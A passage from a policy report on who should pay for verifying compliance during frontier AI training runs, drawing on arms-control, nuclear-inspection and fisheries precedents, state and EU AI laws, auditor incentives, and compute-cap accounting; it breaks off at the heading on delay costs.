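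Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, explains that the United States and Russia wanted verification under New START to be simpler and cheaper than under START, and to interfere less with military operations. They also had 15 years of experience with inspections, and the new treaty set different limits. START had capped each side at 1,100 warheads on mobile land-based missiles, which are hard to count once they leave the factory. New START had no separate limit for mobile missiles, so counting them at the factory gate mattered less.

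Politics also played a part. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Democrats blamed an unpublished agreement between the Bush administration and Moscow, which they said left President Obama no choice. The decision to leave Votkinsk is therefore weak evidence that anyone carefully compared the gate's cost with its value.

Periodic checks were still a reasonable replacement, because a missile lasts for decades. An inspector who misses one at the factory can find it years later at a base and read its identifier. Chips also last for years, so governments could track them similarly, with registers and occasional visits. But a computation leaves only the records that somebody kept.

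New START also had a backup that AI agreements would lack. Both countries watched each other's missiles by satellite and would have done so without a treaty. The Congressional Budget Office cites unofficial estimates of about $1.5 billion for one of the most capable satellites, but that spending was not a cost of the treaty. The Oxford Martin School concludes that countries can learn little about each other's computations from outside, so AI verification depends much more on the inspected country's cooperation.

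A guarded gate protects secrets well. At Votkinsk, inspectors saw what came out of the factory but not how it worked inside. Network taps around a data centre follow the same principle, but model weights can leave a data centre far more easily than a missile can leave a factory. A single fast link could carry the reference model's 810 gigabytes of weights out in 16 seconds. An inspector who replays part of a training run also needs the weights themselves, whereas an inspector who measured a missile's second stage learned only its size.

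### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses both continuous and occasional inspections and funds them separately. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stayed at destruction plants whenever they were operating. Inspectors occasionally visit ordinary chemical factories whose products could also go into weapons, and some of these visits are limited to 24 hours.

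A state that owned chemical weapons had to pay to destroy them and, unless the OPCW's executive council decided otherwise, for inspectors to watch the destruction. Industry inspections are paid for from the common budget, which all members fund in shares based on the UN's scale of assessments. This division makes sense because the states that owned the weapons created the danger, while most chemical companies are doing lawful business.

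Under this payment rule, the OPCW paid its inspectors first and then billed the states, some of which were slow to reimburse it. The late reimbursements contributed to a cash shortage around 2001 that forced it to cut back on inspections. An AI verifier that charged developers could avoid this problem by collecting the money before a run began.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $15–70 million a year for the US–Soviet agreement, a narrower forerunner of the convention, suggests what the checking cost. The estimate leaves out the cost of destroying the weapons, because the United States already planned to destroy them. Estimates for AI should likewise leave out whatever a developer would pay for anyway, such as DeepSeek's deterministic software.

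Destroying a stockpile is the closest of these precedents to a training run. The work has a definite end, and nobody can test what was in a shell once it is gone. Continuous presence was worth paying for because a later audit would have had only paperwork to examine. Inspecting the destruction was also easier than policing a training run, because the states that let inspectors in mostly wanted to get rid of the weapons, while inspectors of a training run cannot assume that the developer wants the constraint to hold.

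### Reactors and herring boats

In the United States, companies have paid for inspectors at nuclear power stations for decades. The government also tried to make fishing boat owners pay for inspectors on their boats, which led to a Supreme Court case.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power stations since the late 1970s. Each site normally has at least two, who stay no more than seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges by the hour for inspections and also collects an annual fee, recently around $5 million per reactor.

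Two inspectors, each working 1,800 hours a year at about $300 an hour, cost roughly $1.1 million annually. For the 67 days of the reference run, they would cost about $200,000, or 0.2% of the run's budget. The operator pays but cannot choose its inspectors or negotiate their fees, which removes much of the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor.

The safety benefit of this spending is hard to measure because no comparable US plants operate without resident inspectors. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years, and the inspectors on site had missed it. Inspectors can be present and still fail to check the right part of a plant, and this risk is even greater in a training run, where there is little to see.

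The herring dispute involved much smaller sums. Government-funded observers already sailed on some trips off New England to record fish that boats caught by accident. According to the appeals court opinion in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2023), the council that manages the fishery began planning extra monitoring in 2013 to reduce uncertainty about the catch. Under the final rule, the government would pay the administrative costs and the owners of selected boats would pay for the monitors. The appeals court opinion in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2022) cites the government's estimate that a monitor would cost $710 a day, which could reduce the fleet's annual returns by about 20%.

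A large reactor that sells eight million megawatt-hours a year at $40 each earns $320 million, so its annual fee is less than 2% of its revenue. Returns differ from revenue, but the gap is still very wide. A monitor costs about the same on any boat, so the expense burdens the lowest-earning owners most. Over the reference run, $710 a day would total less than $50,000.

The owners argued that Congress had allowed regulators to charge the industry only in certain fisheries, and herring was not one of them. The government replied that its power to require a monitor on board included the power to make the owner pay. In June 2024 the Supreme Court used the case to end *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but did not decide who should pay for the monitors.

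The question went back to the lower courts. Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen's Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld* reports that Judge William E. Smith again ruled for the government, because Congress had let the agency make rules it considers "necessary and appropriate". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an appeal in that case was under way and *Loper Bright* was on hold.

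The fisheries agency had already suspended the monitoring in 2023 because it lacked the money for its own administrative share of the cost. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the head of the agency wrote to the council, asking it to "revise and potentially withdraw" the payment rule. A lawyer for the fishermen wrote the update and has an interest in presenting the letter as a victory.

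The courts had to decide only whether the agency could charge the boats, so the case doesn't show whether the extra data was worth $710 a day. Congress explicitly told the NRC to collect fees from the nuclear companies it inspects, while the fisheries agency had to infer its power to make boats pay from more general language. A regulator that tried to charge AI developers on a similar inference could spend years in court, by which time the training runs it wanted to check would be long over.

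## Payment rules in AI law and proposals

The herring dispute arose because Congress had not clearly stated who should pay. New York and Illinois have avoided that problem for AI by passing laws that let an agency charge the largest developers for the cost of regulating them. But the charges cover only administration. Neither the laws of California, New York and Illinois nor the EU's AI Act requires anyone to check a training run in progress.

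### What the laws require

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, applies mainly to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The reference run, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would fall below the compute threshold. From January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

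The auditor examines whether the company has published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, followed it and reported on it as the act requires. The company has to show the auditor unredacted documents, though it may insist that the auditor read them in a reading room and may restrict note-taking. The audit doesn't involve watching a training run. But if the company wrote a compute cap into its framework, the auditor would have to consider whether the company had kept to it, perhaps months after the run and probably from the company's own records.

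*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have the yearly audit done, and $3 million for each later one. Five auditors working at one developer all year would cost about $2 million in wages. The audit is a review of documents and should need far fewer people, so it probably costs less than the maximum first fine. If Illinois extended the audit to continuous checks on training, a developer might find it cheaper to pay the first fine than to comply.

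New York's law requires reports but no outside audit. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and send a state office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from internal use of their models. An earlier version required audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) blames the change on months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

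From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The shares are "pro rata", but the section does not specify whether they are based on revenue, computing or the number of developers. Illinois may charge similar fees.

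The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the state's main frontier law, also relies on reports. It chiefly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents. Developers must disclose whether they used outside assessors but don't have to use any. An earlier version would have required an annual audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

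Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws on 9 September 2026, both concerning verifiers. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to have its application rules, criteria and suspension procedures ready by January 2028. It does not require the agency to have designated any organisation by then, although Stan described that date as the deadline for certifying them.

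SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", on terms that don't depend on the findings. Companies don't have to hire a verifier. Earlier drafts let the state charge applicants and designated verifiers, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but the final law contains no such fee and no appropriation for the agency's work. The agency will have to use its existing budget unless legislators find money elsewhere.

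Under the companion law, AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to pay an annual fee to join a public registry, which is due by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An analysis for the California Legislature estimated that a 2025 version would cost $5–10 million a year, funded partly from general taxation. If fees had to cover all of that and 25 auditors joined, each would pay $200,000 to $400,000 a year. A fee that size might keep out a small non-profit, though a global accounting firm could afford it.

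The EU relies more on its own officials. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers of such models must also test them for serious risks at their own expense. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act also set up a scientific panel to advise the Commission, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Developers pay no levy for these evaluations, so the Commission has to fund them from the EU's budget. National governments may owe fees when they call on the panel's experts.

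| Law | Outside check | Who pays for the check | Who pays for the authority's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2026 | Yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | Large developers, if the agency charges fees |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | No one | Large developers, in shares |
| California, SB 53 | None | No one | The state |
| California, SB 813 | Voluntary | The company that asks for it | The state, from existing budgets |
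| California, AB 1405 | None required; registers auditors | Whoever hires the auditor | Auditors, perhaps with help from taxpayers |
| EU AI Act | When the Commission decides | The EU, apart from the developer's own tests | The EU and national governments |

Federal law may follow the Illinois model. A discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would require large developers to retain a federally licensed verifier twice a year. That would double the number of audits without changing who chooses the auditor.

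### When the company chooses its auditor

Auditee-pays rules are popular with legislators because the company that creates the risk pays to have it checked, the state needs little new money, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to learn the company's systems well.

The same hope gives the auditor a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Illinois and California ban the crudest inducement, a bonus for a clean report, but a disappointed client can still hire someone else. Suppose that an auditor earns a profit of m a year from a client, expects to keep it for n more years, and is r more likely to lose it after reporting a violation. If hiding the violation comes to light with probability d and then costs the auditor D, honesty is the better business when

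d × D > r × m × n

If the auditor would earn a profit of $500,000 a year for five more years and r is 50%, it stands to lose $1.25 million by being honest. If one in twenty cover-ups is discovered, D has to exceed $25 million, which may be more than a small firm is worth. If one in four is discovered, D has to exceed only $5 million.

So a government could let audited companies keep paying their auditors and change the other terms instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies, which would raise d. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditor and client. A five-year contract that the company can't end early would lower r for most of its term.

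California weakened one of these protections in AB 1405. An earlier version of the bill banned auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor who expects a job offer afterwards has much the same conflict of interest as one who wants another contract.

### A pool, a levy or taxes

If companies pay into a common pool and a regulator assigns the auditors, r falls to nearly zero because a client unhappy with its auditor can't switch to another. In June 2026, Anthropic, which would have to contribute to such a pool, proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators could stay independent of any single developer. Wages for a permanent team of five at each of ten developers would total about $20 million a year.

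Having a regulator assign auditors works only if there are enough of them. California business groups told legislators in 2025 that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with too few resources for complex audits. If only two or three firms were competent, the regulator would have little choice, and a poorly matched auditor would waste engineers' time at the developer. It would help to assign auditors for several years at a time, and to let a company object to an auditor with a specific conflict but not pick the replacement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise could work in consortia.

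A pool also weakens control over prices, because the regulator agrees to a fee that others pay. Competitive bidding for a place on the list would restore some of that control.

A levy goes to the regulator, which does the checking itself or supervises those who do. New York already has a system for this. If its office cost $10 million a year, the top of California's estimate for its own registry, and ten developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to owe the levy.

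Relying on so few payers makes the income fragile and could make the regulator reluctant to offend them. If three of the ten dropped out, the others' shares would rise to about $1.4 million. New York partly addresses this risk by charging any large developer that operates a frontier model even partly in the state. A developer that moved its headquarters would still owe the charge, and giving up New York's customers would cost most companies far more than paying it.

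New York couldn't use this levy as written to pay for checks on training, because it covers the cost of administering the act's duties to publish, report and file. Legislators would have to add the checks and the power to bill for them, or risk the argument the herring fishermen made.

Tax funding is the best protection against dependence on the industry, and it suits work that benefits every developer and the public, such as writing standards or improving replay methods. But legislators can assign a task without paying for it, as California did in SB 813. Even the auditors' fees under AB 1405 go into a fund that the agency can spend only when the legislature allows it. Multi-year funding would help, because without it a verifier could lose its budget halfway through a training run and the developer would not have to wait.

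### Gifts, insurers and large customers

Philanthropy can pay for checks before any law requires them, including work that no company has a reason to buy. Brundage and colleagues want donors, along with companies, investors and insurers, to fund public assessments of audit quality. But donors can stop giving at any time, and may own shares in the companies being audited. Keeping a constraint in force for years requires steadier funding, so donations are more useful for starting an auditing profession than for running one.

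Donated computing, such as the credits METR used at OpenAI, leaves the developer in control of the auditor's main tool. The bans on result-based payment may not cover this. A developer that gives out credits in small batches could put pressure on the auditor without mentioning the findings, because the auditor knows the developer decides on the next batch. The two sides could agree on the full amount before work starts. Better still, a pool could buy the credits at the normal price. METR's $400,000 would be 2% of the $20 million pool.

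Insurers have a better motive than most payers because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but their losses stop at the policy limit. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident. Suppose a $1 billion accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, a check would remove that risk, and the developer has $100 million of cover. The check would be worth $1 million a year to society, but the insurer would pay at most $100,000 a year for it. Compulsory cover of $1 billion would close this gap if insurers were willing to sell it.

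Breaking a compute cap may also cause no insured loss, even if it defeats the purpose of an international agreement. Insurers are therefore a plausible source of money for checks on security and accidents, but a poor one for checks on limits that mainly benefit rival companies or states.

Large customers could make verification a condition of purchase. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments do this, with stricter terms for health and defence. Customers would then pay for verification through the product's price. A developer could follow the constraint for the model it sells and break it for one it uses internally, so the contract would have to cover the whole company. Few buyers apart from governments are large enough to insist on that.

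A developer may also buy an audit to help its defense in court. Under an early draft of SB 813, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care if someone sued over harm. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The developer gets less legal protection for its money, but it also can't rely on a friendly auditor's certificate to protect it from liability.

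### Dividing the bill between states

Two countries that agreed to limit training would have to divide the cost of checking compliance without a regulator above them. In a hypothetical case, country A has eight million AI chips, country B has two million, and checking costs $10 per chip a year, or $100 million in total.

| Rule | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected state pays | $80 million | $20 million |
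| The inspecting state pays | $20 million | $80 million |
| Equal shares | $50 million | $50 million |
| Shares by national income, if A has 60% of the total | $60 million | $40 million |

If the inspected state pays, the cost falls on the country whose chips cause the concern. But the inspecting state could then demand constant checks at its rival's expense, either to slow the rival down or to learn its secrets. A cap on inspections, like the IAEA's limit on person-days, would contain this, but the two countries would have to raise the cap as the number of chips grew.

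If the inspecting state pays, as it did for the permanent monitoring of missile factories, each side asks only for checks it considers worth the money. But B, with a fifth of the chips, pays four-fifths of the cost because it inspects the other side's chips. If B is also the poorer country, it will be tempted to inspect less, and the checking will be weakest where most of the chips are.

A shared budget is fairer to countries that have no large data centres but still benefit from the agreement, and it can bring them in as members. But it also lets each member weaken the checks by paying late or voting for a small budget. Members could reduce this risk by tying the budget to the number of declared chips and collecting a year's contributions in advance.

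A mixed rule would probably work best. The inspected state would provide space, power and escorts, each side would pay its own inspectors and analysts, and a shared fund would buy the equipment. The inspected state would then have no reason to obstruct inspections by overcharging for office space, and the inspecting state would still have to weigh the cost of sending another team.

### Equipment that both sides have to trust

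Whoever buys a network tap has a chance to tamper with it. If B supplies the taps for A's data centres, A will suspect hidden transmitters, and if A supplies them, B will suspect false readings. Sharing the cost doesn't remove the suspicion, because someone still has to order and receive the taps.

Random selection offers a way out. A orders more taps than it needs, B picks some at random to take apart, and A's technicians install the rest while B's inspectors watch. If B takes apart a share s of the taps and A has altered k of them, the chance that B misses every altered one is about

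(1 − s)^k

If B takes apart half the taps and A has altered seven, B has less than a 1% chance of missing them all. For the reference run's 16,384 chips, at an assumed $1,000 per tap, the extra taps would cost about $16 million. Taking apart 5% would cost less than $1 million, but B would have a 99% chance of finding an altered tap only if A had altered at least 90. That may be enough for a compute cap, because hiding a large run would mean altering thousands of taps, but it is too weak for a rule that A could break on a few machines. Taking taps apart also fails if B's engineers can't recognise the alteration, which is a real danger with complicated chips.

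The computers that replay training are harder to share, because they have to handle the developer's weights and data. Putting them in a neutral country would give neither side control of the building, but the developer would have to send its secrets abroad. It makes more sense to keep them in the developer's data centre, in a room that neither side can enter alone. The MIRI draft uses three clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each side should then pay for its own cluster, since it would not be reassured by one that the other side bought. The shared fund could pay for the third.

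Payment rules should also cover repairs. A technician who replaces a broken part gets another chance to tamper, so both sides have to be present, and the delay costs the developer money. If both sides sealed a store of spare parts from the original random draw, a replacement would take hours instead of weeks. The shared fund should buy these spares at the start, because a country could otherwise stall by disputing the invoice for each part.

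### Who should pay for a false alarm

If a replayed step doesn't match the record, a second check may show that the developer did nothing wrong. That check could repeat one step of the reference run on a rack of 72 chips, which would take about 22 minutes and cost roughly $53 at $2 per chip-hour. Stopping the whole run for a day to investigate would waste about $790,000 at the same price. At a false-flag rate of 1%, the 299 checks of an honest run would cause about three such stops, costing about $2.4 million.

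The most useful rule is therefore that the run continues during the second check, unless the suspected violation could do serious harm in the meantime. For whatever cost is left, each payment arrangement creates a different incentive:

| Arrangement | Who pays for the repeat check | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The company hires the auditor | The company | The auditor earns from repeats but may drop a doubtful alarm to keep the client |
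| Common pool | All the companies | A company with poor records passes the cost to its rivals |
| Levy | The regulator, then all developers through the next levy | Little pressure to reduce false alarms |
| Taxes | The regulator, from a fixed budget | Each repeat displaces another check |
| Gifts or credits | The auditor, from what remains of the gift | The inquiry ends when the gift runs out |
| Insurer | The insurer, then the developer through its premium | The insurer pursues only alarms that point to an insured loss |
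| Inspected state pays | The host country | The other side can use alarms to harass it |
| Inspecting state pays | The country that raised the alarm | It may ignore weak signals |
| Shared budget | All members | Neither side has much reason to economise |

In every row, the developer also bears the delay unless someone compensates it. Making the verifier pay that compensation would encourage more accurate tests, but it could also deter the verifier from reporting mismatches. A regulator with an annual budget of $10 million would lose nearly a quarter of it on a single honest run if it had to compensate the developer for three day-long stops. It would be tempted to avoid the expense by tolerating larger mismatches.

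Charging according to the cause of the alarm is better. The verifier's side should pay when its own test was at fault, but from a separate fund, so that the people who decide whether to raise an alarm don't lose their salaries for raising one. The developer should pay if it lost records, changed software without declaring it or missed a deadline it could have met. If the second check confirms a violation, the developer should pay for everything. Both sides would then have a reason to prevent the alarms they can.

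Chip errors can set off alarms even when nobody is at fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent chip errors in a run like the reference run. If each error spoils one step in a run of a million, 299 random checks have a 3% to 26% chance of hitting at least one spoiled step. A shared fund could cover alarms this rare. But if chip errors cost the developer nothing, it will be tempted to blame them for every mismatch, while a verifier that wants to save money will look for missing paperwork. The cause should therefore be decided by someone who pays in neither case, such as a technical panel with its own budget or, between states, experts from a third country.

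## Who ends up bearing the cost

Payment rules determine who is billed for verifying a training run, but market conditions largely determine who ends up bearing the cost. A developer's $5 million verification bill could fall on one group or be split among several.

| Who may bear it | How the cost reaches them | When this is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Higher prices, slower price cuts or tighter usage limits | Close rivals face the same rule |
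| Investors | Lower profits, or new shares that dilute the old ones | The developer can't raise prices |
| Staff | Smaller pay rises and less valuable shares | Few employers compete for them |
| Cloud providers | Measuring work they can't charge for | Large customers can easily leave |
| Taxpayers | Public inspectors, grants and lost tax revenue | The state does the checking, or the developer is profitable |

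The last row includes a tax subsidy. A profitable US company deducts the $5 million bill from its taxable income, so at the 21% federal rate the Treasury collects $1.05 million less in tax.

For a cost that rises with sales, economists have a rule of thumb:

buyers' share = S / (S + D)

Customers bear S/(S + D) of the cost, where S is the percentage by which sellers expand output when the price rises by 1%, and D is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. Suppose S is 2. If every developer faces the rule, customers have few alternatives, so D might be 1 and they would bear two-thirds of the cost. If only one developer faces it, its customers can switch to a rival, so D might be 6 and they would bear a quarter. The formula assumes many competing sellers, which AI doesn't have, but rivals still reduce the share of the cost that a developer can pass on to its customers.

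However, checking a training run costs the same no matter how much the developer sells. Once the model exists, its most profitable price is the same whether the run cost $100 million or $105 million, so investors bear the extra $5 million at first. Customers may pay later if the expense leads some developers to train fewer models or leave the market, because less competition would let sellers charge more.

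### OpenAI's promise not to bill customers

OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers. A spokesperson said this cost reflected internal research and would not be passed on to customers, according to The Next Web. That is plausible, since monitoring a research model doesn't make it more expensive to answer a customer's question. Raising prices would also have been awkward. In June 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said that cost had never come up with customers before but was now "all of a sudden a huge issue" (Axios, *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*, 2026).

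Customers can be worse off even if prices don't rise. Axios also notes that AI companies sometimes lack the computing power to meet demand. If monitoring uses chips that would otherwise serve customers, those customers may get tighter usage limits or wait longer for a price cut.

Investors bear the remaining cost. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, and The Next Web notes that paying for monitoring adds to its burden as it prepares to go public. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the slowdown looked genuine but said how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* observes that investors in fast-growing technology companies typically accept losses now in exchange for large profits later. If that applies here, future customers may end up paying for some of today's monitoring.

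The promise would be much harder to keep if OpenAI had to monitor customers' own sessions in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, had a gross margin of about 30%, so about $70 of every $100 in revenue went on computing. If all of that was inference, monitoring that raised this cost by 20% would add $14 and cut gross profit from $30 to $16. OpenAI would have to raise prices by 14% to restore the $30, assuming no customers left.

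### Why fixed costs favour large developers

A $5 million verification bill is 50% of the cost of a $10 million training run and 5% of a $100 million run. For a $1 billion run it is 0.5%, which a developer might barely notice.

Not every cost works this way. If C is the cost of the run, F the fixed cost of checking and v the part that grows with the run, then

overhead = v + F/C

Most of the costs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues budget for are variable (v), while engineering is mostly a fixed cost (F). Ten engineers working for a year at $400,000 each cost $4 million, even if the model is small. A large developer that reuses their software over five runs pays $800,000 per run, while a startup that trains one model pays the full $4 million for that run.

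Cloud providers could spread part of this cost more widely. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate how much computing each customer uses, and notes that few customers of any one provider could train a frontier model. A provider could therefore build one measuring system and closely examine only the customers able to train such a model. This would help a small developer prove that it had kept to a compute cap, but not that it had filtered its data. The provider would probably recover the expense through its general prices, so businesses that never train a model would bear some of it.

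### Estimates under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has prompted the most detailed debate about compliance costs in AI. Most of the estimates cover documentation, testing and quality control for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They show how far cost estimates can diverge and why, but they don't indicate what replaying a training run would cost.

The European Commission's 2021 assessment gave the lowest figure, a maximum of around €10,000 for a company that already follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases. A study that supported the same assessment put the first-year cost at €216,000–319,000 for a company with 50 employees and one product, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026).

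Much of the gap comes from quality management systems, the formal procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests products. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from CEPS, the think tank that led the supporting study, estimates that a new system costs €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this out because most companies making AI systems already had one. That may be fair for a maker of medical devices, but less so for a new software company. Verification raises the same problem, since the extra cost depends on what the developer would have done anyway.

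The largest dispute was over the total. In 2021, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that a small business with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied that Mueller had reached €31 billion by applying a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI, although the study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting that alone reduces the total to about €3 billion, or €600 million a year. The total falls further because companies that already met some of the requirements would pay less than 17%. Mueller defended the higher figure by pointing to the cost of quality management and arguing that the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk.

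Later estimates have the same problem. A 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 AI providers. *Making digital regulation work*, which summarizes the study, reports that costs for smaller companies start at about €200,000 a year. The trade group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) cites the same study for a figure of €600,000. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* lists items that add up to about that amount: €300,000 for operations, over €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Interviews can reveal costs that a formula leaves out, but 23 companies is a small sample, and companies facing an unpopular law have a reason to guess high.

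The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) states that there are "no reliable calculations" of businesses' compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It relies partly on a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early, which drew 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. From this survey, the Commission estimated that a lack of technical standards would raise costs by 34% on average. That figure can be reproduced only by counting the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57%. The percentages also suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

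Companies' actual spending will not settle the matter soon, because the deadline for high-risk systems has been postponed. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) reports that an EU law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. According to appliedAI Institute for Europe, the agreement behind that law moved the deadline to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into other products.

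### Which smaller firms pay

Estimates of how many firms the high-risk rules affect also vary. The appliedAI Institute for Europe used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 628 German AI startups from public descriptions. Of the 559 it could classify, 25.4% were high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5–15%. But the institute counted a startup as high-risk if any of its uses of AI was high-risk, whereas the Commission's figure is a share of applications. The startups had about four uses each. If 7% of all uses were high-risk, which is within the Commission's range, and these were spread randomly among the startups, about a quarter of startups would have at least one.

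Ireland's Department of Enterprise's *SME Test AI Act* concluded that most small and medium-sized firms would be unaffected. Few small businesses build AI products, but the burden can be heavy for those that do. Mueller calculated that a €400,000 cost would take about 40% of the profit of a business with €10 million in turnover. *Making digital regulation work* adds that small firms have less say in writing the technical standards, of which about 35 were planned, and that adopting one can take 6–12 months. But in another interview study, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies struggled more with overlapping EU laws than with the AI Act.

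Investors do not seem to have reacted to these costs yet. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no difference in private funding between high-risk and other startups. Investors may expect the costs to be low, or may not have looked into them, so the finding is weak evidence of who will eventually pay.

Compute thresholds protect small developers better than rules based on what a product does, because a company with little money can't afford a very large run. At the reference run's price, 10^25 operations cost about $26 million and 10^26 cost about $260 million. An expense of $5 million would be 19% of the cost of the smaller run and 1.9% of the cost of the larger one. Illinois also limits its rule to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the same expense would be less than 1% of their revenue.

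A fixed threshold protects fewer companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, a run of 10^25 operations costs $13 million, and the $5 million bill rises to 38% of that. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, recommends reviewing thresholds regularly, for example every three or six months. It would also let either high compute or high spending trigger regulation, since a developer could otherwise stay under a compute threshold by replacing machine-written data, which takes a lot of computing, with expensive human-written data. This would cover more companies than Illinois's rule, which requires both high compute and high revenue.

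Thresholds also give developers an incentive to keep runs just below them. A developer planning a run 5% above the threshold could avoid the whole $5 million by making the run slightly smaller. Charging less just above the threshold and more for larger runs would weaken that incentive, though it could not reduce the engineering work that any checked run requires.

### Checking under a compute cap

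How a regulator counts computing can shift the burden as much as who pays the auditor. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training another model used to train it. Narrow accounting can make a large project look like a small developer's work. Under their principles, a regulator would count that other model but exempt existing open resources that a developer gets for free, which helps small companies that build on someone else's open model. Casper and colleagues also suggest counting anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months, so that a large company can't release part of its own project and then treat it as free.

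They wrote about thresholds that trigger regulation, but a cap raises a similar question about the computing used for checking. If it counts, and checking adds a share o to the run, the training allowed under a cap K is

K / (1 + o)

Under a cap of 4 × 10^25 operations, a 10% overhead leaves 3.64 × 10^25 for training, which is too little for the reference run of 3.8 × 10^25. With a 5% overhead, the run would barely fit. A developer whose run no longer fits has to pay for verification and also train a smaller model.

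The burden also depends on whether the cap is set in operations or chip-hours. Deterministic settings mainly leave chips idle, so they add time but few operations. If the cap is in operations, most of the 2–10% overhead in the budget by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't count, and fingerprints and proofs use less than 2% of the allowance. If the cap is in chip-hours, which are easier to check against a register of chips, the whole overhead counts. A chip-hour cap therefore penalises honest developers for running slowly unless the regulator raises it to compensate.

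The alternative is to exempt checking. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. Otherwise, a developer could stay under a limit by cutting its safety work. But they warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents capabilities work as safety work. An exemption of up to 10% of this cap would cover 4 × 10^24 operations, enough for a hidden run a tenth the size of the reference run.

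One proposed remedy is an itemised report that an auditor can check. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, justify any exemption and show how it calculated the compute. Its proponents acknowledge that detailed accounting could be burdensome and could expose sensitive information. The accounting would cost a small developer more relative to its size than a large one.

Replay checks are much easier to exempt safely than monitoring. The verifier chooses which steps to replay and knows roughly how much computing they need, so it can deduct that amount itself. Monitoring, however, is controlled by the developer, who may learn from the results. OpenAI, for example, says it will use what it learns from its alignment research and evaluations to inform training. That is sensible, but monitoring that helps improve the next model no longer serves only to reduce risk. A regulator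 could exempt replays in full and give monitoring a fixed allowance, which would limit abuse of the exemption without requiring a judgement about every job.

### What delay costs, and whom it protects

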